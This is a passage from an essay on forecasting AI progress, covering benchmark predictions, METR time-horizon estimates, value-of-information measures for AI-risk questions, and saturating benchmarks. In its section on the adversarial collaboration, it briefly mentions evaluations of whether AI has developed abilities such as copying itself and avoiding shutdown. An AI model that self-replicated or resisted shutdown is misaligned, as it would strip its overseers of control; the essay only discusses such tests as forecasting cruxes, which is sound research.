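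The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take it literally. She gave more weight to how the model did on the tasks themselves. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Cotra also had a new argument about long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller jobs. If AI agents can divide the work this way, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on much larger projects. She doubts that this will fully work, because people who know only their own piece of a project tend to make worse decisions.

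Her January forecast implied a doubling about every five and a half months, and her March forecast implied a doubling at least once every three and a half months. She had changed her view of the growth rate, though within weeks of a surprising result and before the original question was due.

In August she reviewed ten less formal predictions from January. She had given AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. AI systems had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. One of the harder tasks was writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, and the result depended on whether the proof was enough or the AI also had to explain it well. She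 thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

An early review is biased toward successes, because a task could be settled as a success by August but not as a failure until 31 December. Metaculus corrects for a similar problem when a question resolves early. It averages each forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life and counts the days after resolution as zero. Otherwise forecasters could gain by starting near 100%, when only "yes" can happen soon, and lowering their forecasts later. Cotra partly allowed for this bias by judging whether the unfinished tasks were on track, but those judgments are less firm than a resolution.

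### A better method or a higher number

One XPT participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate future progress. That is a sensible response to a large miss, but it gives forecasters only a direction in which to adjust. Forecasters in the same contest had overestimated progress on robustness to altered pictures, so raising that forecast would have made it worse. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 had mostly been too high, and simply correcting for that would have led her to lower her time-horizon forecast for 2026.

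A forecaster who has learned a method should therefore beat one who only adds last year's error to this year's guess. The forecasts for June 2023 allow a small test of this. The second row of this table is the crowd's new median plus its 2022 error, and the third extends the trend for a year at the pace Steinhardt had estimated.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
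| The same, plus the miss from 2022 | 101.7% | 82.9% |
| Trend continued without slowing | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MMLU, Steinhardt's forecast, made after an hour of discussion, was no more accurate than two rules that anybody could apply in a minute: adding last year's error and extending the trend line. On MATH, the first rule gives an impossible score and the second is 15.5 points too high, while his forecast was off by 3.4 points. He had judged that scores wouldn't jump as much as they had in 2022. This is some evidence of a better method, but it comes from one benchmark in one year, and it doesn't show how much he learned from the 2022 results and how much he already knew about machine learning.

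The Hypermind crowd seems to have learned less, as its MMLU forecast was again far too low. A reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether some of those forecasts dated from the year before and had never been updated. If so, the error was partly due to forecasters who didn't come back to look at their scores.

Better scores from one year to the next wouldn't prove learning either, since some years are easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of situations confuses the forecaster's performance with how predictable the situations were. Weather forecasters therefore compare their scores with those of a simple reference forecast. For AI benchmarks, the reference could be a trend line with a stated spread, fixed before the forecasting begins. Subtracting the reference's log score from the forecaster's keeps the scoring rule proper, because the forecaster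 can't affect the reference. It is more common to also divide the difference by the largest possible improvement, but the resulting score is generally not proper.

Learning might also affect the width of forecasts. For MATH in 2024, Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost the same median, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He credits his calibration practice for the difference. That is plausible, but 2.5 points is a small gap, and because he chose to practise, he may have differed from the experts already.

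An organiser could avoid that last problem by giving detailed scores to only a random half of the forecasters, then asking everyone about benchmarks that neither half had seen. If the scored half had only learned to guess higher, it would do better on benchmarks where progress was fast and worse on those where it was slow. A better method should improve forecasts on both, and the forecasters' written reasons would show whether they had changed how they reached their numbers.

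## How much near-term scores say about the long run

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores well and still have little idea when AGI will arrive or what will happen afterwards. People who care mainly about those distant questions need to know how much a benchmark result should change their views, and whether forecasters who do well on short-term questions deserve more trust on long-term ones. The evidence on both points is thin, and much of it concerns whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, a question far removed from scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

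### The value of an answer

*Value of information* (VOI) is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure it by comparing the forecaster's belief before and after each possible answer. For two yes/no questions, the measure is

VOI = *P*(*c*) · KL(*P*(*U*|*c*) ‖ *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *c*) · KL(*P*(*U*|not *c*) ‖ *P*(*U*)).

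Here *U* is the distant event, such as human extinction caused by AI, and *c* is a "yes" on the near-term question. *P*(*U*) is the probability the forecaster now gives *U*. *P*(*U*|*c*) and *P*(*U*|not *c*) are the probabilities the forecaster would give *U* after a "yes" and after a "no". *P*(*c*) and *P*(not *c*) are the probabilities the forecaster gives the two answers.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For a belief that moves from *q* to *p*, it is

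KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is zero if the belief does not change. It also equals the improvement in log score that a forecaster who now believes *p* expects from reporting *p* instead of the old *q*.

The most valuable question imaginable would reveal whether *U* is going to happen. Its VOI is the entropy of *U*,

*H*(*U*) = −*P*(*U*) ln *P*(*U*) − (1 − *P*(*U*)) ln(1 − *P*(*U*)).

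Dividing a question's VOI by this figure gives its share of the maximum. Without the division, every question would have a VOI near zero for someone who is already close to certain and has little left to learn.

For example, a forecaster might give *U* a 10% chance and consider a benchmark question equally likely to resolve either way. The forecaster would move to 12% after a "yes" and 8% after a "no". The divergences of these two beliefs from the original are 0.0021 and 0.0024, which average 0.0022. The most a question could be worth is the entropy of the 10% belief, 0.325, so this question is worth about 0.7% of the maximum.

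A question that shifts a belief by a fifth has such a small share because, for small changes, the measure grows with the square of the shift. If the forecaster moved to 14% or 6%, the share would be 2.8%. Even if the question moved them to 19% or 1%, the share would be only 17%.

A forecaster's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance of each. Otherwise they should have changed their mind already. This limits how much a confidently expected result can change the belief. If the forecaster were 95% sure of a "yes", getting one could raise a 10% belief to at most about 10.5%, however important the benchmark.

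### Questions from interviews

McCaslin and her colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed the measure to test a way of finding better questions. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. Interviewees then suggested events that would change their estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070. Together, the events form a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches at each possible outcome and shows how the probability of extinction changes along each branch.

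The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and a selection went into a longer survey, where the raters spent around 20 minutes per question. For comparison, the researchers picked ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, mostly for the large number of people who had answered them. Seven of the eight superforecasters rated most of these in a follow-up survey.

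The table shows some of the ratings, as average shares of the maximum VOI for extinction by 2100.

| Question | Source | Due by | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
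| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set out in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Platforms | 2030 | 0.27% |
| AI buys goods and services on its own on a large scale | Interviews | 2030 | 0.02% |
| A question about language models and chess | Platforms | 2030 | 0.00% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (*p* = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

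There were only eight raters, and one of them had a large effect on the result. This rater gave the second question in the table only a 0.5% chance of a "yes", but a "yes" would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Under the formula, that answer scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven raters must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Without that one answer, the interview questions due by 2030 would still have been ahead, but only by a factor of about six.

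The comparison also favoured the interview questions because most of them had been chosen for the longer survey based on high ratings in the quick round, given by the same superforecasters or by colleagues standing in for the specialists. Nobody had screened the platform questions for VOI. The researchers did include two interview questions drawn at random from those that had scored poorly in the quick round, and one of these, about AI buying goods, scored below most of the platform questions. Some of the ninefold lead therefore probably comes from the screening, which a platform could apply to its own questions without interviewing anyone.

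Eleven specialists who were worried about AI also rated thirteen of the questions, including only two from the platform, and each question received four to six answers. One of the platform questions, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, was worth 4.19% of the maximum to the specialists, their third-highest figure, but only 0.14% to the superforecasters. The specialists put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%, and people whose estimates differ this much may not find the same news informative.

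The study provides indirect evidence about benchmark questions. Most of the popular questions were about other subjects, such as brain emulation, restrictions on computing power and American opinion about AI. The ones closest to a test of ability, about chess, reading novels and robot football, were each worth 0.05% or less to the superforecasters. But the specialists' top question, at 14.71%, was partly about benchmarks. It asked whether by 2070 there would still be no AI system that both did well on tests of general ability and showed good signs of being aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its makers intended. Forecasters may learn little about extinction from a test score alone, but much more from a score combined with evidence about how the system behaves.

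The value of a short-term question also depends on the choice of *U*. A jump in FrontierMath scores could be fairly informative about the date of AGI but almost useless for predicting extinction, because extinction also depends on how people use AI and how governments respond. *Conditional Trees* measures a question's value only for predicting extinction.

Some events could give a forecaster reasons both to raise and to lower an estimate of long-run risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why the specialists thought extinction more likely after an AI system had caused serious but limited harm. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The same could be true of an alarming score on a hacking benchmark. If a forecaster expects the two effects to cancel out, the question will have a VOI near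 zero even though its answer matters a great deal.

All these figures are forecasters' predictions about their own future beliefs, and people may not change their minds as they expect to. When the institute went back to the superforecasters in early 2024 to ask about combinations of events, two of the seven who replied had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction since July 2023. Either the news or the exercise itself may have persuaded them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030, when questions begin to resolve, whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

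### Two groups that couldn't settle their disagreement

A question can also be useful because it brings people who disagree closer together, which is different from having a high value of information (VOI). If an answer raises everyone's estimate by ten points, they have all learned something but still disagree as much as before.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration to look for questions that would reduce disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and forecast over eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Their main task was to find *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would most change their beliefs about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe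 by 2100.

At the start, the median sceptic gave such a catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median worried participant gave it 25%. By the end, those estimates were 0.12% and 20%, and many of the people who had changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussions. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair by about 1.2 points, or about 5%.

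One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would have taken a demonstration seriously. Several more years of progress without such a demonstration would have somewhat reassured the worried group.

Progress in many other AI capabilities was not a strong crux, nor were AI's near-term economic effects. This is probably the most direct evidence that ordinary benchmark questions won't settle arguments about catastrophe. But the institute suggests that better benchmarks could make better cruxes, and none of the five benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey existed when the participants met.

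The institute also offers a general reason for the disappointing 5%. It argues that if two people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. But this doesn't follow if they also disagree about how the question will resolve. Suppose two people would both put the risk at 30% after a "yes" and at zero after a "no", so that either answer would end their disagreement. If one gives "yes" a 70% chance and the other gives it 1%, they now put the risk at 21% and 0.3%.

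Differences in what the sceptics and the worried participants expected by 2030, on the indicators they examined, explained little of their disagreement about 2100. The groups even agreed about AI's abilities in the longer run. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

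High test scores would therefore have confirmed what both groups already expected. They disagreed about what would follow, including whether AI systems would develop goals that threatened people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A mathematics benchmark provides little evidence about any of these questions.

### Accuracy as a reason for trust

Even if no benchmark result can settle a distant question, people might use short-term accuracy to judge whose opinion on it to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same people forecast near-term results and risks up to 2100. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

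Accuracy may still be relevant. Even with all 169 participants included, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.15 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Scores based on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. And errors on climate technology could hide skill at forecasting AI, as they did for the specialists.

On AI alone, there is slight evidence that better short-term forecasters worry more about the long run. The specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI results that occurred, and they were also more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI, as Karger and colleagues report. But this is a single comparison, based on four closely related results, between two groups that differ in many other ways.

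Once the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, the institute will be able to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about long-run risk. Accuracy over that period would be more relevant than accuracy over two or three years. Deciding how much weight to give it will still be difficult, because a group that is right about AI in 2030 will have shown that it can forecast seven or eight years ahead, while 2100 will be seventy years away.

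AI Digest's 2025 survey allows a similar comparison for AGI timelines. Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected High-Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups forecast about equally well. Across the five benchmarks, the average forecasting score was −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time (*p* = 0.39).

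The respondents all forecast the same five results, so the test was weaker than it would seem from the number of respondents. High forecasts tended to be accurate on Cybench and inaccurate on SWE-bench Verified. With a slightly different set of benchmarks, either group could have been the more accurate one.

The survey gives no good reason to prefer one group's timelines. It also doesn't show that the timelines are equally plausible, because one year of benchmark scores may fit AGI in 2030 nearly as well as AGI in 2045.

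### The same score with two meanings

People with long timelines may still expect high scores, because they may think benchmarks measure the wrong things. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when they compared views, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reflect progress toward AGI.

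The disagreement is easy to express in the notation of VOI. If *s* stands for a possible benchmark score, a forecaster's belief in AGI by some date is

*P*(*U*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *P*(*U*|*s*),

where the sum covers all possible scores. Two people can agree on every *P*(*s*), the chance of each score, and disagree on every *P*(*U*|*s*), the chance of AGI given that score. A tournament can tell them whether their shared forecast of *s* was any good. It can't tell them who is right about *P*(*U*|*s*), and somebody who thinks the score is irrelevant to AGI won't change their mind whatever it turns out to be.

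Benchmark scores may not translate directly into usefulness. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench give quick feedback and rarely require anyone to do several things at once, whereas a real AI laboratory has millions of lines of code and a lot of work going on in parallel. A system could therefore beat experts on all seven tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception, since the AI companies earned far more than respondents expected. Revenue is an imperfect guide to AGI too, but customers at least pay for work they want done. The superforecasters in McCaslin's study also rated deep-learning revenue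 well above every platform question.

### The case for short-term proxies

Benjamin Tereick's talk *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* gives the most careful defence of asking short questions on behalf of long ones, a practice these results might seem to undermine. Tereick, who gave the talk as a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, calls a question a *short-term proxy* if it is related to the distant question and resolves sooner. Organisers can use the early answer to pay forecasters for accuracy, give them feedback and identify the good ones.

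His example of a distant question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks in fifty years. The proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. He evaluates proxies as a doctor might a medical test. *Sensitivity* is the chance that the proxy resolves "yes" if the distant event will happen. *Specificity* is the chance that it resolves "no" if the distant event won't happen. A perfect proxy would have both at 100%, but a question writer usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

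Suppose, with invented numbers, that superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If it is coming, an early Olympiad medal for AI is 95% likely. If it isn't, a medal is still 80% likely, because a machine could excel at contest mathematics and little else. A medal would then raise the forecast from 50% to 54%, while the lack of one would lower it to 20%. On average, the medal question provides about 4% of the information needed to settle whether superhuman AI is coming, and most of that comes from the unlikely case in which AI doesn't win a medal.

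AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, well within Tereick's five years. He had speculated that an early medal might alarm many people and reduce their disagreement about the threat from AI. People still disagree widely about timelines, at least, as the different AGI dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the Metaculus crowd show. A specificity as low as in the example would explain why the medal did so little to resolve this disagreement, though the definitions of AGI also differ.

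Tereick recommends that specialists write the proxy questions and forecasters supply the probabilities. A specialist can think of possibilities that an outsider would not, such as a particular technical result, but may not be especially good at judging how likely they are. The forecasters estimate the chance of the short-term event, and the chance of the distant event if the short-term one happens and if it doesn't. These numbers are enough to calculate the question's value, so an organiser can pay its author immediately. McCaslin and colleagues divided the work in much the same way.

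Nobody can check a conditional forecast about the distant future, such as what will happen in fifty years if an AI wins a medal now. Tereick suggests adapting a "truth serum", a scheme that rewards honest answers to questions that can't be verified. The organiser first scores each person's forecast of the short-term event in the usual way. Then, for each forecaster, the organiser draws two others at random and finds which of them gave the more similar short-term forecast. The organiser penalises the original forecaster unless that same person also gave the more similar conditional forecast about the distant event.

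In Tereick's model, people who know similar things about the underlying facts should agree on both the near-term and long-term questions. Those facts might include the physical limits on computing, which affect AI both soon and much later. The scheme works if a forecaster's private information is more about these facts than about passing events, such as office politics at a technology company.

That assumption looks doubtful for AI, where people often belong to recognisable schools of thought. Two members of the same school may answer both questions similarly because they read the same essays, and they would tend to escape the penalty even if the essays were bad. The scheme could therefore encourage people to report their beliefs honestly without giving them much reason to check whether those beliefs are true.

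Tereick also considers paying question writers for reducing disagreement instead of for value of information. An organiser could wait for the proxy to resolve and then measure how much closer the forecasters' conditional beliefs are to each other than their original beliefs were. The two methods turned out not to be equivalent, though he had guessed that they would be, at least in some circumstances. The adversarial collaboration shows why the difference might matter to an organiser. For at least half the people in each group, there was a question at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether a catastrophe would happen, but the most informative questions mostly differed between the groups.

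### What a future panel will say

Another way to score a long-range or hard-to-define question is to have forecasters predict what a group of people will say about it on a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel uses several such questions. In one, panelists are given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predict what percentage of the panel will then choose each as the best match. The institute can hold the vote in 2030 and score the forecasts.

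In November 2025, the institute presented forecasts of the share of the panel that would choose each description of progress as if they were probabilities. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

Two forecasters can both predict that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" even if one is barely confident and the other is almost certain. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't show how likely the candidate is to win, because it might mean a narrow lead in a volatile race or a nearly certain victory.

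The two quantities can be far apart. Imagine an expert who is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case and that exactly 23% of the panel will call its progress rapid. This expert thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it and otherwise nobody will. Their average forecast for the share is also 23%. If *V* is the share that chooses "rapid", then

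*P*(*V* ≥ 50%) ≤ (average of *V*) / 50%,

so an average share of 23% is compatible with any chance from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will do so.

It also isn't clear which number respondents should have entered. Someone who saw a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI's abilities and a 49% chance of no progress would expect a nearly unanimous vote either way. Their mean forecast of the vote for "rapid" would be about 51%, but their median would be close to 100%. If some respondents entered their mean and others their median, the panel's average is hard to interpret even as a forecast of the vote.

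When readers objected, a co-author of the institute's report, writing in a personal capacity, defended the use of probabilities. The co-author argued that relying on the judgment of a future crowd had let the institute reward accurate answers, but agreed that the results should mention that panelists would be choosing the best match. By early December, the institute had gone further and corrected both the report and its announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

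The correction did not resolve a second complaint, that the survey has no option for less progress than "slow". Even that description requires AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load some dishwashers. The institute's author replied that anyone who expected less could choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. If panelists disagree this much about what AI can do now, their votes in 2030 will partly depend on how they read the descriptions.

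The panel's AGI question asks for the probability of a majority, so it avoids confusing shares with probabilities. But its deadline is 2100, so a forecaster who says "no" may never get a score. To get feedback sooner, the institute could ask what chance the panel, when it answers again in two years, will give to AGI by 2050. The answer would reflect whatever the experts had learned in the meantime.

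People in the adversarial collaboration saw some value in questions that depend on expert judgment. For both groups, one of the highly informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about the risk from AI. Expert judgment also plays a part in six of the thirteen interview questions that McCaslin and colleagues rated fully, including the top question for superforecasters and the top question for specialists. Benchmark questions are usually much easier to resolve, but a panel of experts can consider evidence that no benchmark records.

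But a forecaster who expects the panel to be wrong in two years has to predict that mistake to score well. If most of the forecasters are also on the panel, they are predicting one another's opinions, and they can score very well for years by keeping the same opinions.

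## Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Benchmark questions become less informative as the best scores rise, unlike questions about what a panel will think. No system can score above 100%, so when the best scores approach that limit, all plausible forecasts lie within a few points of each other. People with very different views about AI can then submit almost the same forecast.

### Two models near the top

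On many tests, scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Weak models solve hardly anything, models in the middle gain quickly, and strong models have few problems left to solve. A simple version of the curve is

score = 100% / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)),

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the test's difficulty, both on an arbitrary scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

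If one model, Alder, has an ability of 4 and another, Birch, has an ability of 6, Alder scores 26.9% and Birch 73.1% on a test with a difficulty of 5. On a test with a difficulty of 0, they score 98.2% and 99.8%. The same difference in ability now separates their scores by less than two points instead of 46. If the easier test has 50 equally difficult problems, Alder will match or beat Birch by chance about 45% of the time.

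Suppose Alder holds the record on the easier test, and two people forecast next year's record. One expects the best model's ability to rise from 4 to 4.5 and forecasts 98.9%. The other expects it to rise to 8 and forecasts 99.97%. The second person expects eight times as much progress, but the forecasts differ by only about one percentage point, or half a problem on a 50-problem test.

A question writer could ask about the error rate instead, since Alder makes seven times as many errors as Birch. But this works only if the answer key is more reliable than the models. If the key is wrong on 2% of the problems, a perfect model will score about 98%, and forecasters will mostly be predicting how models score on those problems.

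The curve is also flat at the bottom, where MATH was in 2021. A benchmark is most useful for forecasting while scores are between the two flat parts, and recent benchmarks haven't stayed there long.

### Horizons longer than a benchmark's life

| Benchmark | Early record | Later record | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9%, August 2021 | 94.8%, by the start of 2025 | About three and a half years |
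| ARC-AGI-2 | About 4% | 95% | About 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, began with 50 research-level problems. Epoch AI (2026) reported in January that all models together had solved only 17 of the 48 private ones. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the January result, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise this large.

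If ability rose steadily along the simple curve, the record score took only about nine months to go from 10% to 90% on Tier 4, and about 13 months on ARC-AGI-2. A benchmark like these can support one yearly question, or perhaps two. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, may not last longer. Its best score was below 1% in March 2026 and had reached 62.7% by September on the harness that ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, uses for like-for-like comparisons. These examples exaggerate how quickly benchmarks in general reach their ceiling, because a test that AI systems still fail wouldn't appear in the table.

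Forecasters have often predicted benchmark scores years in advance. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2030. MATH was still a useful benchmark for the 2024 question. But if the tournament's rules count the record of 94.8% on MATH, the 2030 score can be at most about five points higher, and forecasters must wait years to learn where in that range it falls.

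The 2030 question was still reasonable. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, so they didn't assume that scores would soon approach 100%. But a forecaster who expected this to happen in 2024 and one who expected it in 2029 would both have predicted a score near 100% for 2030. Asking when a system would first reach 90% would have shown the difference between them.

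The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel may have the same problem. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. A system that solves nearly all of the hardest tier could probably already score above 75% on the rest of the benchmark.

One response is to write harder tests. Epoch AI planned a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, and another, with METR, in which AI systems must produce complete software projects. Such tests should last longer, but each starts with no past scores for forecasters to work from, as was the case with MATH in 2021. The alternative is a scale that continues across tests.

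### An index made of many tests

Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025 because single benchmarks were saturating and no longer compared the leading models well. The index combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It developed from Rosetta Stone, a project with Google DeepMind to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

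Examiners face a similar task when students sit different papers, and they use a family of methods called item response theory. In a common version, the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 100% / (1 + *e*^−*k*ᵦ(*a*ₘ − *d*ᵦ)).

This is the same S-shaped curve, except that each benchmark now has its own difficulty *d*ᵦ and steepness *k*ᵦ. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to be run on every benchmark, because an old model and a new one can be compared through other models that share some benchmarks with each of them.

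Because the computer estimates everything together, a new result can change an old model's value even when the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose a model called Alder scored 50% on an old test and another called Birch scored 88%. With a steepness of 1, that puts Birch 2 units ahead. Birch also scored 50% on a newer test that Alder never took. If Alder later takes the newer test and scores 20%, that result implies a lead of only 1.4 units. Giving the two tests equal weight reduces Birch's estimated lead to about 1.7.

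The revisions can be small. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI has estimated recent progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so the 0.4-point difference equals about ten days of progress. Such a revision matters only when a question's threshold is very close to the result.

A change in the scale itself would matter more. Adding ten points to every model's ability and every test's difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the absolute numbers are set by convention. A question writer can avoid this problem by asking how far the best model will be above a named older one, with both values taken from the same table. That gap would still change if Epoch AI stretched the scale, so the question's rules should cover that case too.

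Epoch AI's index has no maximum value, but it can't precisely measure a model that scores 100% on all of its benchmarks, because any sufficiently high ability would fit those scores about equally well. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding benchmarks that the best models fail.

A question also has to specify whose index counts. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI. METR used AECI to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Forecasts of Epoch AI's index shouldn't be scored using that figure.

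### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then has a model try it several times and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explained in March, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the two values that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

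METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only about an hour and ten minutes. The wide gap between the two means the curve is shallow, with *β* near 0.6. The curve predicts 40% success on tasks that take a person 24 hours, only slightly below the 50% it predicts at 12 hours.

Results vary a lot among tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third, according to METR. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that people commonly misread the horizon as the length of time a model can work alone, and that many overstate how precise the measurements are.

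### Estimates near the longest tasks

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully completing just five of those (METR, 2026). The times for the rest are estimates, and no task is longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data on where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

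When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March had a similar effect. The fitting procedure penalized large values of *β*, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices matter even more. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on the five from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

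By early 2026, METR was calling the expanded suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report, even though it had just doubled the number of long tasks (METR, 2026). In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite. In one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered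 useful.

To resolve AI Digest's question about how fast the horizon doubles in 2026, someone will have to decide whether a suite with more open-ended work is similar enough in difficulty to count as a successor.

### Doubling times

Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for models that were already tested. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both changes made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

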